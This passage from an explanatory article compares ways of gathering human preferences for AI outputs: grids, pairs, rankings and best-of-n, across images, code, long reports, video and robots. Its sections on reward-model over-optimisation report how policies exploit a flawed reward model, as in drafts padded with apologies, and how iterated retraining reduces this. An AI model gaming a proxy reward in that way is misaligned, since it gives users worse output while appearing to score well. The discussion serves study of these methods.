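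It is not settled whether training the policy is better than keeping a separate chooser. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* compared the two in theory, using bit strings in place of text. When the model being trained could represent the right solution, fine-tuning on good outputs learned faster than best-of-n selection as responses got longer. Otherwise, the better method depended on why the model could not represent it.

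Training without a reward model does not prevent over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that win rates, as judged by GPT-4, follow the same curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline in win rates.

### What "essentially optimal" means

Gui and colleagues also proved a result that people often cite in favour of best-of-n selection. Among all policies with the same KL divergence from the original, the one with the highest win rate against it multiplies each output's likelihood by e^(cu), where c depends on the KL divergence allowed. Best-of-n selection comes within one percentage point of that policy's win rate, and the gap shrinks as n grows from 2. They add that reinforcement learning would lead to nearly the same policy if developers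 replaced each score with a suitable function of it, such as the output's rank.

The proof assumes that the chooser ranks outputs by their true quality. If a manager never makes mistakes, no other way of reweighting the policy's drafts would win noticeably more often without moving further from the original policy. With a reward model, the guarantee covers only the win rate by that model's own scores. In the example of the repeated apologies, choosing from 1,000 drafts gives a nearly perfect win rate by the reward model's scores, but the notices are worse than average.

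Even with an error-free chooser, the result is limited, because win rate does not measure the size of an improvement and KL divergence is a poor guide to what readers notice. Gui and colleagues saw response lengths change a great deal with little effect on the estimated divergence.

### Choosing, training and choosing again

Once a company has stored enough of the choices its customers make when they send notices, it trains a reward model on them, uses that model to improve the policy, and shows customers drafts from the new policy. The company pays nothing extra for the training judgements, because customers were making them anyway. But if the reward model also screens the drafts, customers never see the ones it wrongly rejects, so the company should occasionally show them an unscreened draft.

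The company needs fresh choices because the old ones were between drafts of a kind the policy no longer writes. Suppose many early drafts left out the date. The reward model learns to score drafts with a date higher, and soon the policy includes one in every draft. Good drafts may now differ from bad ones in ways the early judgements hardly covered, and the policy may have picked up new habits, such as long apologies, that no customer has had a chance to reject.

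Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of replacing the reward model as the policy moves. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, their reinforcement learning curve implies an extra gain of

β × d × log k

The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together.

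Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small language models. In each round, a large reward model stood in for people and judged pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. With only one round of judgements, the policy's true score collapsed below zero once it had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the original each time stayed above zero at that distance. Improvement slowed after the third round, roughly in line with the formula, and some over-optimisation remained.

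Training the reward model on the judgements from all rounds worked best. Part of the advantage came from having more data, since by the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large as the newest set. When Wolf and colleagues kept the number of judgements fixed and sampled from every round, the result was only slightly better than using just the newest judgements. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did worse than pooling the data, but the gap was smaller with larger reward models.

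The starting point for each round of training also mattered. The most reliable policies were trained from the original model each time, using the improved reward model. Policies that continued from the previous round kept its faults, and after over-optimising in the second round, their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. New judgements had improved the reward model by then, but could not repair a policy that had already lost most of the variety in its outputs.

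## Which kinds of output suit each method

How many candidates to show a person, and whether to show them together, depends largely on how long the output takes to generate and check. An image generator can fill a screen with candidates in seconds, and a user can dismiss most of them at a glance, whereas a coding agent may work for an hour on one attempt that takes a programmer almost as long to check. Unless otherwise stated, counts of judgements in this section refer to the number of answers given.

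### Grids of images

The image service Midjourney returns four images for each prompt, according to its *Getting Started Guide*. The user wrote the prompt and has nothing else to read. All four images are on the screen at once, so the user can compare them without having to remember any.

Rough versions allow much larger grids. One prompt in Midjourney's current Draft mode produces 24 small images and uses 0.4 minutes of processor time, according to the company's *Draft & Conversational Modes*. A standard prompt uses 0.8 minutes, or 1.3 in high resolution, according to Crosley's *Midjourney 8.2 Guide* (2026). If a standard prompt produces the usual four images, each takes 12 seconds, compared with one second for a draft.

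If the judge makes no errors and quality is normally distributed, the best of 24 images is on average 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four is 1.03 above. The user may not get the exact image they chose. Midjourney's buttons generate new, higher-resolution versions of the chosen draft, so the choice also guides a second round of generation. Adobe's *Generate images quickly using Fast mode* (2026) describes a similar mode in Firefly, where users compare small variations and can then enlarge the one they like.

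A large grid of images helps much more with finding a good image than with learning what the user likes. If the images are equally good, a choice among four gives as much information as 1.5 pairwise comparisons, and a choice among 24 gives only as much as 1.9.

### How the public image datasets asked

The public datasets of image preferences used choices, pairs and rankings, and their published sizes count different things.

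Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, collected choices that people were already making. On a public chat server, users typed a prompt, received up to four images and sent their favourite back to be refined. The researchers extracted 25,205 of these choices from the chat history to create the HPD v1 dataset. In 94% of them, the user chose from four images.

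*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a website where users compare images in succession. The user sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one, and this continues until the user changes the prompt. In a pilot, the researchers also tried sets of four images and pairs, both without a tie option. Pairs with a tie option produced the most engagement and the highest agreement between raters. Chance agreement is higher when there are fewer possible answers, which may explain part of the higher agreement compared with sets of four. It cannot explain the higher agreement compared with pairs without ties, which have two possible answers rather than three.

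For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired people to rank images, then split the rankings into pairs. Most rankings covered four images, and a smaller test set used nine or ten. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had 9 to 19 people judge each pair, and added choices Midjourney users had made among four images.

| Dataset | What people answered | Published size | Answers given |
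|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1 | Best of two to four | 25,205 choices | 25,205 |
| Pick-a-Pic | Pairs, with ties | 968,965 "rankings" | 968,965 |
| HPD v2 | Rankings of four, nine or ten | 798,090 choices | 111,515 |
| HPD v3 | Pairs, plus best of four | 1.17 million pairs | At least nine per pair, except for the Midjourney choices |

HPD v2's published size is slightly smaller than Pick-a-Pic's, but producing it took only about a ninth as many human answers. If all the images were equally good, HPD v2's rankings would be worth about 460,000 evenly spread comparisons. Published descriptions can also obscure how people gave their judgements. Annotators for *ImageReward* (2023) ranked images, but the *Human Preference Score v2* paper lists that dataset's 137,000 judgements as pairwise comparisons.

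Researchers still train on these collections. *FestDPO* (2026), a study of fast image generators, used a later version of Pick-a-Pic with 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts.

With both formats, outsiders often misjudge what the user wanted. When other people tried to guess the choices in HPD v1, they were right 42% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random guesses. For Pick-a-Pic, where some ties earned half a point, people who had not written the prompts scored 68.0% and random guesses 56.8%. Corrected for chance in the same way as kappa, these scores are 0.22 and 0.26. In each case, a model trained on the users' choices predicted them slightly better than the people did. An image service should therefore ask the person who wants the picture, who is already looking at the candidates.

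Paid judges are more useful when the choice between candidates depends on quality as well as taste. In the HPD v2 test set, annotators agreed 93% of the time when comparing the old model GLIDE with Stable Diffusion 2.0, but only 65% of the time for two versions of Stable Diffusion. Of the pairs that annotators judged for HPD v3, only those with very strong agreement were used for training. This removes careless answers, but also many pairs on which people's tastes differ.

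### Grids for pictures, pairs for taste

Midjourney uses both methods, for different purposes. Users pick a picture from a grid, but Midjourney's *Personalization* guide tells them to judge pairs so that the service can learn their taste and apply it to their later prompts.

The first few hundred ratings matter most. According to Midjourney's undated announcement *Profiles and Moodboards*, a profile needs at least 40 ratings, and should be fairly stable by 200 and improve somewhat further by 2,000. The Decoder reported that when version 7 launched, users had to judge 200 random pairs before they could use it. That effort is soon worthwhile for someone who makes many images, but someone who wants one birthday card would do better to pick from a grid.

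The pairs could be better chosen. The writer gwern judged 5,445 of them and noticed little benefit after about 400. Many pairs showed unrelated subjects, such as a photograph of a swimsuit model next to an abstract painting. The answer could then reflect the subject, the medium or a flaw in one image, and the service could not determine which. Other pairs had answers that were easy to predict. As gwern pointed out, an answer that a model can predict with 95% confidence carries less than 0.29 bits of information, compared with one bit when both answers are equally likely.

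As a remedy, gwern proposed comparing images that differ only in style. This fits the rule of choosing questions that the system cannot predict but the judge can easily answer. The suggestion that 50 well-chosen comparisons might do better than 1,500 of the existing ones is a guess from one user's experience. It is more plausible for personal taste than for general quality, because the system has only one person's preferences to learn.

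Nijijourney's *introducing personalization* describes an informal test of whether pairwise comparisons capture individual taste. The developers of this anime-style image service had participants judge pairs, built a personal style from each person's answers, and put images made in those styles into one mixed set. The writer found many of the images dubious, but the people whose styles produced them kept picking them as favourites.

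Training on pairwise comparisons can optimize for the wrong thing when a service shows users a grid of images. It rewards a model for making every image safely attractive. The user needs only one excellent image, and gwern argued that training should optimize for the best of a batch. A change that makes images more varied but slightly worse on average can improve the best image in a large grid, even if the new images lose most pairwise comparisons.

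### Several attempts at one programming task

OpenAI added best-of-n generation to its coding agent, Codex, in June 2025. According to OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026), the feature produces several responses to one task at once, and the user can pick the best approach. Plus, Pro, Team, Edu and Enterprise subscribers received the option, according to *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, a post on OpenAI's forum.

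Programmers can also request multiple attempts from the command line. *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a setting that runs two, three or four independent attempts, and *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that it was still available in June 2026. OpenAI's *Command line options* labels the command that includes this setting as experimental. Crosley's guide to Codex notes that the agent was still passing tasks to the cloud in late November. Cursor, a rival code editor, introduced a similar option in October 2025 that lets up to eight agents work on one prompt.

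Attempts run in parallel, so four attempts use four times the computing but take only as long as the slowest one. In August 2025, OpenAI cut the median time to start a task from 48 seconds to 5 by reusing prepared environments. The programmer's time is harder to save, because each attempt may change dozens of files, and two attempts may solve the problem so differently that showing them side by side helps little.

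Automatic tests can reduce the amount of reviewing. Suppose each attempt takes 20 minutes to review and has an independent 50% chance of being correct. Suppose also that the tests pass every correct attempt and one in five of the wrong ones.

| What the programmer reviews | Average number reviewed | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All four attempts | 4 | 80 |
| One at a time, until one is correct | 1.9 | 38 |
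| All attempts that pass the tests | 2.4 | 48 |
| Those that pass, one at a time, until one is correct | 1.1 | 23 |

Making four attempts instead of one raises the chance of getting at least one correct from 50% to 94%. In the last row, this takes the programmer about three minutes longer than reviewing a single attempt. But a programmer who stops at the first correct attempt may miss a clearer or simpler one.

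A person still has to check the code, because a sixth of the attempts that pass the tests are wrong. Tests also don't measure whether the code is readable or changes more than it should. An AI reviewer can check for such problems and pass the two most promising attempts to the programmer, perhaps with a summary of how they differ. If both are correct, the programmer makes a pairwise comparison between designs.

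However, AI reviewers are a weak substitute for tests. Vaughan summarises a Carnegie Mellon study of general-purpose agents in which running more attempts raised the quality of the best one, but models could not reliably pick it out from their own attempts. A model that misread the request when writing the code may well misread it again when reviewing. The same mistake may also appear in all four attempts, which would put the true chance of at least one correct attempt below 94%.

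When every attempt has the same fault, the programmer should correct the instructions instead of generating more. In the Carnegie Mellon study, performance with repeated revision peaked after three to seven turns, then declined as old material accumulated in the agent's working context. After several corrections, it may be better to start again with a clearer request.

OpenAI does not appear to have published figures on how often users pick each attempt or reject them all. Such figures would help settle how many attempts are worth running. For instance, if users nearly always picked the first attempt shown, many probably did not read the others.

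### Long texts and expert work

Generating a long report costs much less than paying an expert to read it. If a report takes 30 minutes to read, a pair takes an hour and a set of four takes two hours, before any rereading. The reader cannot take in two reports at once, even side by side on a screen. They may cover the same points in a different order, so even finding the passages to compare takes work.

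The set-size formula gives larger sets when the judge must first read a long case file, but it holds only if errors do not increase with the number of candidates, which is doubtful for long reports. Translators in Zouhar and colleagues' study managed three versions at once, but these were translations of the same paragraphs. For independently written reports, two may be the practical limit.

One way around the limit is for the expert to choose between outlines, before any report is written. Suppose the model writes four outlines that each take two minutes to read, and an outline's quality correlates at 0.5 with the finished report's. Suppose also that the expert judges everything she reads without error.

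| Procedure | Outputs read | Minutes | Expected gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read two full reports and keep the better | 2 | 60 | 0.56 |
| Choose the best of four outlines, then read the finished report | 5 | 38 | 0.51 |

The outlines give nearly the same improvement in under two thirds of the time. They would help less if the main risk were a false statement or a miscalculation, since these may not appear until the full text is written. To catch such errors, a model or a specialist could check individual claims before anyone compares whole reports.

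### Pairs in chat services and on public sites

Chat services usually use pairwise comparison. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows two answers to a message and asks which the user prefers. The user needed only one answer, so the second is extra reading, and a third or fourth would make people more likely to skip the question. The service gets a judgement from someone who knows what the message was for.

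Public comparison sites use pairs to rank models. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type their own prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one or call a tie. The site combines the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, so it can rank a long list of models even though each visitor compares only two at a time.

Closely matched models take many votes to tell apart. If one model would win 60% of votes against another, about 100 votes are enough to distinguish its lead from an even split with 95% confidence, but if it would win 52%, about 2,400 are needed. Leading models are often that close, which is one reason adaptive selection did little to help Roy and colleagues with newer models.

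Collecting more votes does not remove a bias that voters share, such as the tendency to favour long and heavily formatted answers. Since 2024 Chatbot Arena's operators have offered rankings that adjust for this tendency. Voters also cannot easily check a claim about law or medicine, so a confident wrong answer can beat a cautious correct one. If a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, that score is likely to be too high, even if the versions are equally good. This effect is known as the winner's curse.

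A few prompts can also dominate a public collection. In Pick-a-Pic, the 4.7% of distinct prompts that appeared more than 50 times accounted for 34.9% of the examples. Kirstain and colleagues gave examples from frequent prompts less weight in training. They also capped the number of answers per user, raising the limit over time, and banned people who judged unreasonably fast. Comparison sites for text could take the same precautions.

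### Video, sound and robot motion

Pairwise comparison suits video better than best-of-n selection does. People cannot take in a video at a glance, so they have to watch the candidates one after another and remember the first while watching the last. The case for pairs is even stronger with sound, because two recordings played together are unintelligible.

Midjourney nevertheless makes four video clips per prompt by default, though users can ask for one or two. A set of four takes 8 minutes of processor time in standard resolution and 26 in high resolution, according to Midjourney's help article on video, updated in June 2026. A standard clip therefore uses two minutes, about ten times as much as a standard image and 120 times as much as a draft image.

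Comparing four clips is manageable here because each lasts only five seconds and plays when the user points at it. Watching all four takes 20 seconds, and replaying one is easy. The user can later extend a chosen clip to 21 seconds. Watching four clips of that length would take 84 seconds, so it makes sense to choose early and extend only the winner. However, the first five seconds might not show every problem, such as a character's face that starts to distort later.

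A physical robot performs each candidate in real time, so generating a candidate takes as long as watching it. People can watch recordings side by side, but they cannot feel a handover in a recording. In Gupte and colleagues' study, participants experienced roughly two handovers per answer, so the robot must usually have repeated the current favourite. Repeating it takes time, but it saves participants from comparing a new handover with their memory of one from several minutes earlier.

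Robots also suit successive comparison because developers can adjust speed, position and force between questions.

### Choosing a method

In the table, "grid" means that a person sees all the candidates together and picks the best. Several conditions often apply at once. For example, an architect who wants one picture of a building today needs a grid, but if she expects to make hundreds more in the same style, she also has a reason to judge some pairs.

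| Condition | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to generate, quick to judge | Grid of four or more | Extra candidates take little time and raise the quality of the best one. |
| Cheap to generate, slow to judge | Tests or a model screen many candidates, then a person compares two | Computing replaces most of the reading, and the person can catch faults that the screening misses. |
| Costly to generate, quick to judge | A ranking of a few candidates if the answers are for training, otherwise a small grid | A ranking gets more information from outputs that were expensive to make. |
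| Costly to generate, slow to judge | One candidate at a time, with revisions | The judge can stop at the first acceptable one, and a fault in one attempt can guide the next. |
| One-off task | A person chooses directly | There are too few later prompts to repay the judgements needed to train a reward model. |
| Recurring task | Pairs or rankings, stored to train a reward model | Later prompts can repay the early judgements, and pairs keep near-duplicates from splitting the vote. |
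| Adjustable candidates | Successive comparison | Each answer can improve the next candidate. |
| Independent candidates | One question about the whole set, if it is easy to view | Earlier answers cannot improve later candidates, so a series mainly adds questions. |
| Candidates that people must watch or hear in turn | Pairs, repeating the current favourite | The judge has to remember only one candidate while watching another. |
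| Judges available once | A grid, a ranking or pairs prepared in advance | The developer cannot use one answer to choose the next question. |
| Judges available over many rounds | Adaptive pairs, with new candidates as the policy changes | Earlier answers show which comparisons are still uncertain, and new candidates reveal new faults. |
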